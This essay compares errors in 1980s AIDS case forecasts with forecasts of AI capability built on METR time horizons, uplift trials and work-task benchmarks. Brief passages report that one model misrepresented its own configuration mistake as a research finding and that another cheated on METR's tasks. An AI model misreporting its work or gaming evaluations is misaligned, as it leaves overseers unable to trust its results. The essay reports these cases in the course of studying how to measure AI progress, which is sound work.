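The projection contained two errors that partly cancelled out. The data left out some patients, which made the forecast too low, and the trend overshot, which made it too high. If the data included two thirds of patients and the trend overshot by a factor of 1.28, the uncorrected forecast was 0.85 times the truth. Multiplying by 1.5 corrects for the missing patients but not for the trend, so the forecast becomes 1.28 times the truth. GAO had good evidence about the missing patients, but its audit did not test the trend. Someone who knew only that the data missed a third of the patients would naturally conclude that the forecasts were too low, and the subtitle of GAO's report, *Undercounts Weaken Estimates*, suggests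 the same.

GAO still had good reason to correct the data. Two errors that cancel in one year may not cancel in the next, and a hospital system planning for everyone dying of HIV needed to know about the missing third. But the episode is a reason to test the trend before scaling it up. The slowdown in diagnoses began about two years before GAO reported in June 1989. Yet forecasters had mostly used only cases diagnosed before July 1987, to avoid the break that the new definition caused in September. That was a sensible decision about data quality, but it excluded the months in which growth changed.

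Multiplying a projection by a constant assumes that the reporting system will miss the same share of patients in the future as in the past. If doctors report two thirds of cases one year and three quarters the next, the number of reports rises by 12.5% even if the number of patients does not change. A curve fitted to the reports then extrapolates the improvement in reporting as if it were growth of the disease. The CDC thought that reporting had probably improved in the mid-1980s, but judged the evidence too weak to justify a correction and assumed a constant share.

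Where a correction is applied also matters. Plumley, one of the modellers whose work GAO reviewed, had built a simulation of how individuals infected one another. After reading a draft of the audit, he corrected the model's input data instead of its output, and his forecast rose by 40% rather than 50%. He explained that if more people had already fallen ill in the early years, the high-risk groups would run out of uninfected people sooner.

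### Tasks that developers kept back

In METR's trials of programmers, too, the missing data differ systematically from the data that remain. Experienced developers of open-source software (programs whose code anyone may read and change) list the tasks they plan to do on their own projects. Each task is randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, and the developers record how long it takes. In the first trial, with data from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The result surprised many people and is often cited as evidence that AI helps less in practice than its test scores suggest.

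METR (2026) then described a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, AI cut task time by an estimated 18%, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the 47 newcomers, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change.

METR distrusts these numbers, with good reason. More developers than before refused to take part because they were unwilling to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part admitted holding back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 by hand. Others submitted such tasks but left them undone when they were randomly assigned to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50,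 which probably deterred some people for reasons unrelated to AI.

For example, a developer might have ten tasks of equal length, with AI saving 5% of the time on eight of them and 60% on the other two. The true saving is 16%, but if the developer keeps the two tasks where AI helps most out of the trial, the measured saving is 5%. Leaving out a fifth of the tasks cuts the estimate to less than a third of the true figure. METR points out that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be affected, and that this limits the bias. But the bias can still be large if that minority accounts for most of the gain.

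So the trial gives something closer to a lower bound, and a forecast of AI's economic effect that relies on it will probably be too low. The trend will also be too flat, because developers who come to depend on AI hold back more of their work in each round. There is some bias the other way, since several developers said they chose different kinds of tasks, ones that suited AI, when they had it. The time saved on those tasks need not equal a gain in useful output.

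AIDS statisticians could tell how many people were missing from the CDC's case reports by comparing them with death certificates, which existed whether or not a doctor cooperated with the CDC. METR has no such independent record of the tasks missing from its data, so multiplying by a correction factor, as GAO did, would be hard to justify. The nearest equivalent for AI is probably the records that programming tools leave. METR notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had written about 4% of the code changes recorded on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code. That figure measures use, and nobody yet knows how to convert it into hours saved. Developers' own estimates of their gains are no substitute, since METR found in its earlier study that they can be quite unreliable. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, in which people would be more willing to go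 without AI, and assigned tasks, so that participants cannot choose which ones to do.

### Guessing how many people were infected

In 1986, forecasters had no count of infected Americans to correct, so at the Coolfont meeting they estimated the number. They multiplied the size of each group at risk, such as gay men or people who injected drugs, by the proportion thought to have the virus, and added up the results. This gave 1 to 1.5 million infected people, at a time when doctors had reported 21,000 AIDS cases.

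The group sizes and infection rates were both guesses, because nobody had counted the groups and the antibody test was a year old. The estimate multiplied the two, so their errors multiplied too. If a group was 30% smaller than assumed and its infection rate was 30% lower, the true number of infections was only 49% of the estimate. The infection rates were probably too high, because people who came forward for testing or joined medical studies early tended to have more reason to worry than others in the same group.

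By the 1989 workshop the CDC had much better data and estimated that about 750,000 people were infected at the beginning of 1986. The low end of the Coolfont range was a third above that estimate, and the high end was double it. The later reconstruction by Chen and colleagues put the number of people living with HIV in 1985 at about 420,000, which suggests that even 750,000 was too high.

The range nevertheless remained in use for years. The Institute of Medicine reviewed it in 1986 and did not challenge it. The CDC lowered it slightly in 1987, to between 945,000 and 1.4 million, and in 1988 returned to 1 to 1.5 million, this time as its estimate for 1988. GAO pointed out that if 1.5 million was the upper limit in 1988, after two more years of infections, it had been "a considerable overestimate" for 1986. One forecaster, Pascal, had used 1.5 million for 1986 in his upper bound and combined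 it with an assumption that half of infected people would develop AIDS within five years. This inflated the forecast, and the two numbers were also inconsistent, because if people fell ill that fast, far more of the 1.5 million should already have had AIDS.

The workshop's way of dealing with biased samples is worth copying. It had test results from several groups, each unrepresentative in a known direction. Applicants for military service had low rates of infection, partly because the forces discouraged gay men and drug users from applying. At their rate, about 300,000 Americans would have had HIV. Federal prisoners had high rates, which would have meant 1.5 million infections nationwide. Neither figure was a good estimate, but they were believable lower and upper limits. After weighing the biases in these and other groups, the CDC arrived at 800,000 to 1.2 million. Calculations that worked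 backwards from AIDS cases, and so had quite different weaknesses, ranged from 650,000 to 1.4 million, so the two methods agreed on about a million.

### Clinics and households

The same problem also arose globally. In many countries the main evidence on HIV came from antenatal clinics, which tested blood from pregnant women. This sample was convenient but unrepresentative, because every woman in it had recently had unprotected sex and most of the early clinics were in towns, where HIV was more common than in the countryside. During the 2000s more governments ran household surveys, in which fieldworkers visited a random sample of homes and asked people for blood.

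In 2007 UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV/AIDS, estimated that 33.2 million people were living with HIV, 16% fewer than the 39.5 million it had published the year before. The largest single reason was India, where the estimate fell from about 5.7 million to 2.5 million after the country tested about 100,000 people in a household survey in 2005 and 2006 and added many clinics to its surveillance. When UNAIDS applied the new methods to 2006 as well, it got 32.7 million for that year, so measured the same way the number had risen slightly, even though the published totals showed a steep fall.

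Household surveys are biased in the other direction, because they miss people who are away from home, in prison or on the street, and because some people who suspect that they have HIV refuse to give blood. India's data also remained weak for the majority of people outside the high-risk groups. *Fitting HIV Prevalence 1981 Onwards for Three Indian States* (Bhatnagar, Dutta and colleagues, 2016) compared two models for Tamil Nadu. In the model fitted to clinic data, HIV prevalence peaked at about 0.6% of adults in 2000 and fell to 0.3% by 2010. In the model built from data on sexual behaviour, it rose to 1.6% by 2009. The models agreed reasonably well on sex workers and on men who have sex with men, but their estimates for the whole population differed fivefold because so little was known about the behaviour of everybody else.

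### Software tests and ordinary work

Software data play a similar role in AI forecasting to the one antenatal clinic data played in AIDS projections. METR's time horizon, the trend that forecasters extend most often, comes from programming tasks. Like pregnant women's blood samples, these tasks are convenient to use, because they are plentiful and a computer can check most of the answers. The same features make it unusually easy to train AI on software, so AI probably improves faster there than in work that is hard to check quickly. If so, a forecast that applies the software trend to the whole economy will overestimate how soon AI will advance elsewhere.

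It is uncertain how well results in one field represent others, even among technical subjects. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on the mathematics part of Epoch's index but 164 on software, where Fable 5.1 scored 167, so which model leads depends on the subject sampled. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tests models in 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance and biology, and the best model scored 12%. That is far below the near-perfect scores on older tests, but the tasks were chosen to be hard, so the score is weak evidence about average work.

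Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) did not intend GDPx to represent the whole economy. Their follow-up paper, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticises other broad tests for choosing fields by their share of the economy. They expect AI's effects to be concentrated where companies will pay most for it, and they deliberately left out government and real estate. That sample may be right for forecasting AI companies' revenue, and a sample of software work may be right for forecasting how much AI speeds up AI research. Neither is suitable for forecasting employment in general, just as military recruits are not a suitable sample of the whole population.

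Published tests also become less representative with age, because developers train on similar questions. The company Mercor wrote new questions to extend a public test of professional tasks and ran the same five models on both versions. Scores were 13 to 27 percentage points lower on the new one. Mercor sells data to AI developers and gains if people distrust free tests, and its questions may be harder. Still, some of the public scores seem to have reflected familiarity with the test, because harder questions alone should have lowered all the models' scores by similar amounts. Instead, Claude Fable 5 had the lowest score of the five on the public version (78.6%) and the highest on the new one (65.3%).

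In the first full round of *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models 11 tasks from Epoch's ordinary work, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. They graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees, where 100% means that the model could take over the task. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work, and the models may have met the easier requirements, so the score doesn't show that they are two thirds of the way to automation. In one task GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models.

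In November 2026 Epoch repeated the exercise with six newer models. According to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none reached the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmarks. The index ranks models against one another, so a forecaster who had only the index could not have told whether the leaders' work would meet the standard.

These tests show that benchmark scores overstate how much work AI can take over now. They don't show whether benchmarks also overstate the speed of improvement, just as the undercount of AIDS cases did not by itself show whether the trend was too steep or too shallow. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, which can help answer this question because it has been run more than once. The index consists of real freelance projects in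 fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered. According to The Decoder, the share of projects on which AI did at least as well as the professional rose from 2.5% to 16% in eight months. So AI's performance on real work can start much lower than the benchmarks suggest and still improve very fast. Part of the rise may come from the set-up, since the newer agents could operate graphical programs directly and had a second AI agent to criticise their drafts. That part would reflect better test conditions, like a rise in recorded AIDS cases that came from doctors getting better at reporting.

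Epoch's own series understates AI's progress, and the error will grow with time. Epoch dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable one at the first attempt in most cases and staff have partly automated that step. The effect is small so far, since restoring the task with a perfect score would raise the average from 65% over 11 tasks to about 68% over 12. But if Epoch retires every task that AI masters, the average could stay near 65% for years while AI took over most of the organisation's work, and a forecaster extending that line would predict no progress. Epoch could easily avoid this by keeping retired tasks in the average or publishing a running count of them beside it.

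## Extending the curve of past growth

Once statisticians have corrected the counts as far as they can, the simplest way to forecast is to fit a curve to them and extend it. The forecaster has to choose a curve but doesn't need a theory of why the numbers are rising. Two teams projected American AIDS cases from much the same early figures, but one chose a curve that rose too far and the other chose one that turned down years too soon.

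### A quadratic that overshot

The Coolfont figure of 270,000 came from Morgan and Curran, in *Acquired Immunodeficiency Syndrome* (1986). Morgan ran the statistics branch of the CDC's infectious disease centre, and Curran directed its AIDS programme. They first checked whether cases were growing exponentially, doubling in a fixed time, and found they were not. Cases had taken six months to double to 2,000 by July 1983, but took 11 months to double from 10,000 in May 1985 to 20,000 in April 1986. From July 1983 to April 1986, each doubling took about 20% longer than the one before.

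The lengthening of the doubling time greatly affected projections for the end of 1991, 68 months away. At a fixed 11 months per doubling, cases would have doubled 6.2 times, from 20,000 to about 1.45 million. At six months per doubling, the total would have passed 50 million, a fifth of the American population. If each doubling had continued to take 20% longer than the last, the total would have been about 290,000, close to what Morgan and Curran projected with a more careful method.

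The forecasters first corrected for late reports, which raised the number of cases diagnosed through April 1986 from 20,076 to 25,000. They then applied a modified Box–Cox transformation to the monthly counts. In its standard form, this replaces each count y with (y^λ − 1)/λ. A λ of 1 leaves the shape of the curve unchanged, a λ near 0 amounts to taking logarithms, and values in between compress large counts less severely than logarithms do. They transformed the counts to make their scatter around the curve roughly equal throughout the period, as the calculation of error bounds requires. Finally, they fitted a quadratic, a + bt + ct², where t is time, and extended it to 1991.

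In the resulting path, the square root of the yearly count rises by roughly 29 each year, from 126 in 1986 to 272 in 1991. If that pattern continued, the yearly count would never stop rising, but its percentage growth would shrink every year. The table compares the projection with figures from the CDC's *AIDS cases and deaths, by year and age group, through December 1999*, with adults and children combined.

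| Year | Projected in 1986 | Diagnosed (1999 table) | Error | Projected rise on the year before | Rise in the 1999 table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 15,800 | 19,372 | −18% | | |
| 1987 | 23,000 | 29,070 | −21% | 7,200 | 9,698 |
| 1988 | 33,000 | 36,064 | −8% | 10,000 | 6,994 |
| 1989 | 45,000 | 43,399 | +4% | 12,000 | 7,335 |
| 1990 | 58,000 | 49,446 | +17% | 13,000 | 6,047 |
| 1991 | 74,000 | 60,472 | +22% | 16,000 | 11,026 |

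The 1999 table includes people who met later, wider definitions of AIDS, so it exaggerates how far the projection fell short in the early years and hides some of its later excess. In 1988 the Public Health Service's *Report of the Workgroup on Epidemiology and Surveillance* put the true figures for 1986 and 1987 at 17,100 and 25,200, only 8% and 10% above the projection. The projection was 12% too high for 1989, 33% for 1990 and 51% for 1991, compared with the reported diagnoses that Karon and colleagues estimated in 1992. Both the 1999 table and these earlier estimates show that the projection was too low at first and too high later.

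Comparing the projected and actual yearly totals would have revealed nothing alarming before 1989, but comparing the yearly increases would have revealed the problem earlier. In 1988 the projected total was still below the actual one, but cases rose by about 7,000 that year, against a projected 10,000. The Public Health Service checked the projection in 1988 against the totals for 1986 and 1987. It found the totals slightly above the projection, partly because the definition of AIDS had widened, and used the same method again. The new forecast was 365,000 cases by the end of 1992, with 80,000 in 1992 alone. By the end of 1993 the CDC had counted about 48,000 diagnoses for 1992 under the definition that this forecast used. Late reports would have raised that count, but hardly by the 32,000 needed to match the forecast.

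The approach worked over a short span. *The epidemiology of AIDS* (Curran, Morgan and colleagues, 1985) had extended an earlier polynomial and predicted that the number of cases would double within a year, which it nearly did. The longer projection failed because growth slowed faster after 1987 than it had before. In the 1999 table, the square root of the yearly count rises by about 30 a year up to 1987 and about 19 a year from then to 1991. Infections had probably peaked by 1985, but the diagnoses up to 1986 could not show this.

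Morgan and Curran acknowledged this limit. Their model assumed that observed trends would continue unchanged and made no allowance for drugs, vaccines or prevention. The oddest result was that people infected by blood transfusion were projected to rise from 2.0% of adult cases in 1986 to 2.5%, or 1,800 people, in 1991, even though blood banks had been screening donors since the spring of 1985. Morgan and Curran noted that the model might overestimate this group, but correcting this would have required a different kind of model.

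### A bell curve that undershot

In March 1990 Dennis Bregman and Alexander Langmuir of the University of Southern California published a much lower forecast in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. They used Farr's law, which dates from 1840 and holds that epidemics rise and fall along a symmetrical bell-shaped curve. The Globe and Mail's *Experts challenge U.S. report on AIDS forecasting decline* (1990) listed their figures as 920 reported cases in 1982 and 19,333 in 1987, with projections of 21,978 for 1988, 21,604 for 1989 and 18,363 for 1990. They projected that new cases would fall to 921 in 1995 and that the whole epidemic would total about 200,000.

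The method divides each year's count by the previous year's to get a growth ratio, then divides each growth ratio by the one before it to get what epidemiologists call the second ratio. On a bell curve sampled once a year, the second ratio is constant. This is because the logarithm of a bell curve is a parabola, so the logarithm of the growth ratio falls along a straight line, and the growth ratio itself falls by a constant factor each year. Nishiura (2007), in *Lessons from previous predictions of HIV/AIDS in the United States and Japan*, gives the value that Bregman and Langmuir used, 0.8647, which corresponds to a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.6 years.

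Their 1988 figure implies a growth ratio of 1.315 for 1987. Multiplying that ratio by 0.8647 gives 1.137 for 1988, and 19,333 × 1.137 is about 21,978. Repeating the step gives all their other figures, including 921 for 1995. The table also shows the years that the newspaper left out, next to two later counts. One includes only people who met the CDC's narrow 1986 definition, as tabulated at the end of 1993.

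| Year | Growth ratio | Projected cases | Diagnosed, 1986 definition | Diagnosed, 1999 table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1.137 | 21,978 | | 36,064 |
| 1989 | 0.983 | 21,604 | | 43,399 |
| 1990 | 0.850 | 18,363 | 29,245 | 49,446 |
| 1991 | 0.735 | 13,497 | 30,892 | 60,472 |
| 1992 | 0.636 | 8,578 | 29,717 | 79,477 |
| 1995 | 0.411 | 921 | | 69,172 |

This forecast was wrong even allowing for changes in the definition of AIDS. The count under the narrowest definition, which is too low, stayed near 30,000 cases a year while the forecast's bell curve fell below 9,000. The CDC's running total passed 200,000, the forecast total for the entire epidemic, before the end of 1991.

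The journal published two critical editorials beside the article. Morgan and Curran, whose own curve was by then too high, wrote one with a colleague. The journal's editor told reporters that three eminent reviewers had urged publication and added, "Only time will tell." Bregman thought the result called for a change of strategy, because focusing on rising numbers distracted from the problem that would persist after the peak.

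Nishiura mainly objects that Bregman and Langmuir never gave a reason to expect a symmetrical curve. Nothing about how HIV spreads or causes illness requires one. Several things distort a bell shape: the incubation period has a long right tail, infected people moved into the country, and antiretroviral drugs later changed the timing of illness. Critics at the time also had direct evidence against the forecast. A survey of blood samples from the late 1980s implied that the number of people infected was about five times the total number of cases the curve predicted, and most infected people could expect to fall ill.

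The arithmetic also had a weakness that someone who knew nothing about HIV could have found. Six yearly counts give five growth ratios and only four second ratios, so the forecast depended on a constant estimated from four numbers. In the 1999 table, the second ratios for those years are 0.77, 0.94, 0.85 and 0.93. Their average is 0.87, very close to the value Bregman and Langmuir used, but they are far from constant. If the two men had used 0.94, the same calculation would have put the peak in 1991 and the cases for 1995 at 18,600, which is 20 times their figure. It would also have come within 4% of the narrow count in 1990, 1991 and 1992. That match proves little, since picking 0.94 takes hindsight, but the calculation shows how sensitive the forecast was to small changes in the constant.

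Both teams fitted a quadratic, but on different scales. Morgan and Curran used a Box–Cox transformation of the case counts that behaved much like a square root, and projected 74,000 cases for 1991. The other team fitted a bell curve, which is a quadratic on a logarithmic scale, and projected 13,497. Extrapolating any downward bend on a logarithmic scale soon produces a steep fall in cases. The early figures did not show which scale was right.

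Linear extrapolation could also produce forecasts that were too high. In Japan, a government working group took the HIV infections reported from 1985 to 1992, scaled them up for undiagnosed cases and assumed that infections would keep growing linearly. Nishiura found that the group's AIDS forecasts were well above the outcome for every route of transmission examined. The scaling factor was also wrong, so the linear assumption explains only part of the error.

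### METR's time-horizon trend

The nearest thing in AI to the early AIDS case count is METR's series of time horizons. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out how the organisation now calculates it:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. Most tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
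2. The AI system attempts every task six times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the chance of success as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The horizon therefore measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI can work alone. AI agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, METR first estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes (later estimates were about three hours). On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were also new to the projects, so a two-hour task is one a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Somebody who already knew the project might need much less.

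METR then plots the horizons against release dates and fits an exponential. In its original series, for 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. Among models released from 2024 onwards, it doubled roughly every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published in November 2026, extended the test with much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. That is a tenfold rise each year, compared with just over threefold on the original trend.

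Any single horizon estimate is rough. Before the November update, the suite had become too easy. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only five of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, it included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and had estimated the rest. Human times in the November suite are also mostly estimates. A model's behavior can affect the estimate as much as the tasks do. METR could not give a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 because the model cheated on some tasks. The horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 if it left those runs out, and more than 270 if it counted them as successes.

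The doubling time is much more certain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. In every version, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. Multiplying all the horizons by the same number shifts the line on a logarithmic plot without changing its slope, so errors that affect all models alike have little effect on the forecast date. At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 moves the date by only about four months.

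ErnestScribbler points out a possible bias that would not cancel. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, it has underestimated how long those tasks take, and the doubling time would be wrong as well. The correction for unreported AIDS cases likewise depended on the share of missing cases staying constant as the numbers grew.

The choice of scale matters here as it did for AIDS. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human, so going from three minutes to 30 is as big an advance as going from 30 minutes to five hours. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption and estimated the relationship from the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty barely rose between two and 30 minutes, but elsewhere the relationship was close to METR's straight line. A model's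 time horizon could therefore grow from three minutes to 30 with little real improvement. The best models had passed 30 minutes by the end of 2024, so their earlier growth overstates how much they improved, and the continued fast growth since then is all the more impressive.

### Steady, accelerating or slowing growth

A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 50 times a 40-hour week. Going from the November 2026 horizon to a horizon of one working year takes 5.6 doublings, and the date of reaching it depends almost entirely on how long those doublings take.

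| Assumption about the doublings | Time to a working year | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Each takes 20% less time than the last | 13 months | End of 2027 |
| Each takes 3.6 months | 20 months | Mid-2028 |
| Each takes 20% longer than the last | 33 months | Summer 2029 |
| Each takes 7 months, the pace of 2019–2025 | 40 months | Early 2030 |

In the third row the doublings lengthen, as those of AIDS cases did between 1983 and 1986. In the first row they shorten, so growth is faster than exponential. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes a fifth less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 3.6 / (1 − 0.8) = 18 months, and the horizon becomes infinite in May 2028. An infinite horizon is less absurd than it sounds, since it would mean only that a task's length no longer made the AI fail. A person who can run a one-year project can often run a two-year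 one without learning anything new. But when doublings shorten, a small error in the rate of shortening can move the forecast from years to months.

*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in 2025 by the group behind the AI Futures Model, used this kind of accelerating curve, which did badly on its first test. In the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) reported that METR had measured an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5, up from 20 for the previous best models. One reader replied that the scenario's curve reached four hours by the end of 2025, and could not see how any model would reach eight times GPT-5's horizon that year. No model did, but by May 2026 METR had measured an 80% horizon of just over three hours, more than seven times GPT-5's. The accelerating curve was some months too early, but a forecast for spring 2026 based on the reader's doubts would also have been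 poor.

The evidence for acceleration has grown since then. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Answers in these fields are easy to check, which makes the fields well suited to reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model improves by trial and reward. Epoch AI found no speed-up on another test, made up of unusual machine-learning problems, but it had only about a year of earlier data to compare against.

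AI may also be speeding up its own development, which METR examined from inside the company in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the process from going further. Outsiders cannot check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Still, if AI shortens the time needed to build better AI, there is a reason to expect acceleration, whereas Bregman and Langmuir had no comparable reason to expect a bell-shaped curve.

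METR does not fit a curve that levels off. It explains that the left side of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so when the data come only from that side, tiny differences in them lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. The same problem applies to Farr's law. But by 1987 the yearly growth of AIDS cases had been slowing for as long as anyone had counted them, and forecasters misjudged how fast it would keep slowing. The growth of time horizons has not slowed over the period METR has measured.

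### Claims that progress was levelling off

People have announced a plateau in AI several times since 2024, usually because something real had slowed down. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought the gains from scaling pre-training had plateaued. Pre-training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text, had driven most of the progress until then. Developers turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason at length before they answer. In December OpenAI released one such model, o1, with a time horizon of about 40 minutes. Within fourteen months the best horizon was 12 hours. Growth from pre-training may well have weakened, but the trend in time horizons continued because another source of growth replaced it.

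GPT-5 prompted the next round of doubts. By METR's first estimates, the horizon rose from 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 in April 2025 to 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 in August. That is a doubling time of six to seven months, which is close to the original trend and disappointing only to people who expected acceleration. Six months later, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon four times METR's updated estimate for GPT-5.

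In early 2026 some forecasters expected the fast pace to end that year or the next. They reasoned that developers had been increasing their spending on reinforcement learning very quickly from a small base, and could not keep up that rate once it took up a large share of their computing budgets. The argument is sound but limited, and the prediction may still prove right. But the pace had not slowed by November 2026, when METR's latest doubling time was shorter than before.

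*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) appeared the day after METR's November update and raised a different challenge. It compared forecasts with new data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs at work inside those companies. According to Faisal, Naam estimated that models could complete tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success. Estimates derived from METR's trend for the same models were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. For the *AI 2027* scenario, the gap was more than a hundredfold and had roughly tripled since June.

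Naam is right that clean, checkable tasks make AI look more capable than it is in real work. Epoch's trials on its own work and OpenAI's data show the same gap. Its effect on the date of any milestone depends on whether it is constant. If horizons at work grow as fast as those on METR's test, a 33-fold gap delays a milestone by five doublings, or about 18 months at the current pace. If they grow more slowly, as Naam believes, the delay keeps lengthening, but the evidence for slower growth covers only June to October.

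The 80% horizon is also unusually sensitive to impossible tasks, which real work may include. If 15% of the tasks that employees assign are impossible as stated, a model must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and if more than 20% are impossible, it has no 80% horizon. Naam acknowledges that critics raised both this problem and the possibility that Anthropic, which has published less, is well ahead of the other two companies. Employees probably also give models harder work as the models improve, which would hold the measured horizon down while ability rose.

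So far, people who trusted the time-horizon trend have done better than those who bet that it would end, and even some who trusted it were too cautious. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast the best 50% horizon at the end of the year. Extending the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours. Cotra suspected that growth had sped up, raised the guess to 24 hours, and put an 80% chance on the horizon being below about 40. Seven weeks later, the forecast already looked much too low because Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of around 12 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By November the best models had horizons of about a working week, roughly the top of Cotra's range.

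### Tasks that have no curve yet

Even a trend that holds perfectly can mislead forecasters about AI as a whole, because it covers only the work that AI can already do to some extent. Erdil, writing for Epoch AI in March 2025, accepts that extrapolation is usually the more reliable method for such tasks. For tasks that AI cannot yet do, there is no trend to extend, and forecasters tend to assume that future systems will be better versions of present ones. Erdil expects most of the economic gains to come from these tasks, and therefore expects people who rely on extrapolation alone to greatly underestimate AI's effects.

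Erdil's examples are persuasive. Around 2013 economists expected computers to take over work that a programmer could spell out in advance, but deep learning then succeeded at tasks nobody could spell out. In 2016 Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, published a table of what AI could do. It included none of the abilities that stood out in 2025, such as programming, mathematics and answering questions. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add only about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. He assumed that language models could affect roughly 20% of tasks, weighted by wages, and that automating them would be cost-effective in 23% of cases, which leaves under 5% of the economy's tasks. Erdil thinks the estimate is reasonable for a better version of the language models of the time, but by 2034 AI should be able to do many tasks that those models could not attempt.

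Erdil chose these examples to make a point, and they all err in the same direction. The rival method estimates what a machine would need from the human brain's computing power and learning. Its best-known forecast is Ray Kurzweil's 1999 prediction of human-level AI in 2029. That date has not yet arrived, so the method's record is too short to show that it does better than extrapolation. Still, the weakness Erdil identifies in extrapolation is real, and Morgan and Curran had the same problem. Based on about 300 patients, they projected that people infected through heterosexual contact would grow from 2% of adult cases in 1986 to 5% in 1991. The epidemic had barely reached this group by 1986, so they had little past growth to extend.

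METR's November update included some work of this kind, in which researchers asked models to design new tests of AI for METR's own use and METR's staff graded the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff judged none of the designs useful, and that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to Faisal, the staff had rated every model's designs "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but this time rated those from Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". This is progress, but nobody can extrapolate from grades like these to the date when the designs will be good enough to use. There are also too few such tasks to say how quickly the models are improving at them.

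AI may be improving more slowly at research judgement than at easily checked tasks for a lasting reason. Reinforcement learning needs a quick signal of success, and it may take years to learn that a research direction was badly chosen. If that is the obstacle, the time-horizon trend could continue for a long time while judgement lagged behind. But AI is also being used for AI research, which might find a better way to train models on hard-to-check tasks. The first sign would be a sudden jump in performance on tasks for which there had been no trend.

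### Signs that a curve is failing

A projection's growth rate becomes inaccurate before its level does, as happened with the AIDS projection for 1988. Forecasters who extend the time-horizon trend should therefore write down the doubling time they expect and check it against new data, as well as checking whether the newest model is above or below the line.

A forecast made in November 2026 could give specific numbers. If the horizon is about 40 hours then and doubles every 3.6 months, the best public model should reach about 400 hours by November 2027. If the doubling time goes back to seven months, it should reach only about 130. Growth would still be very fast in the second case, but the faster trend would have ended. The two paths separate by about an eighth of a doubling a month, so if single measurements can be off by a factor of 2.3, the gap will take around nine months to grow as large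 as the error in one measurement. A forecaster can therefore learn very little from a single disappointing model, as GPT-5 was to many people.

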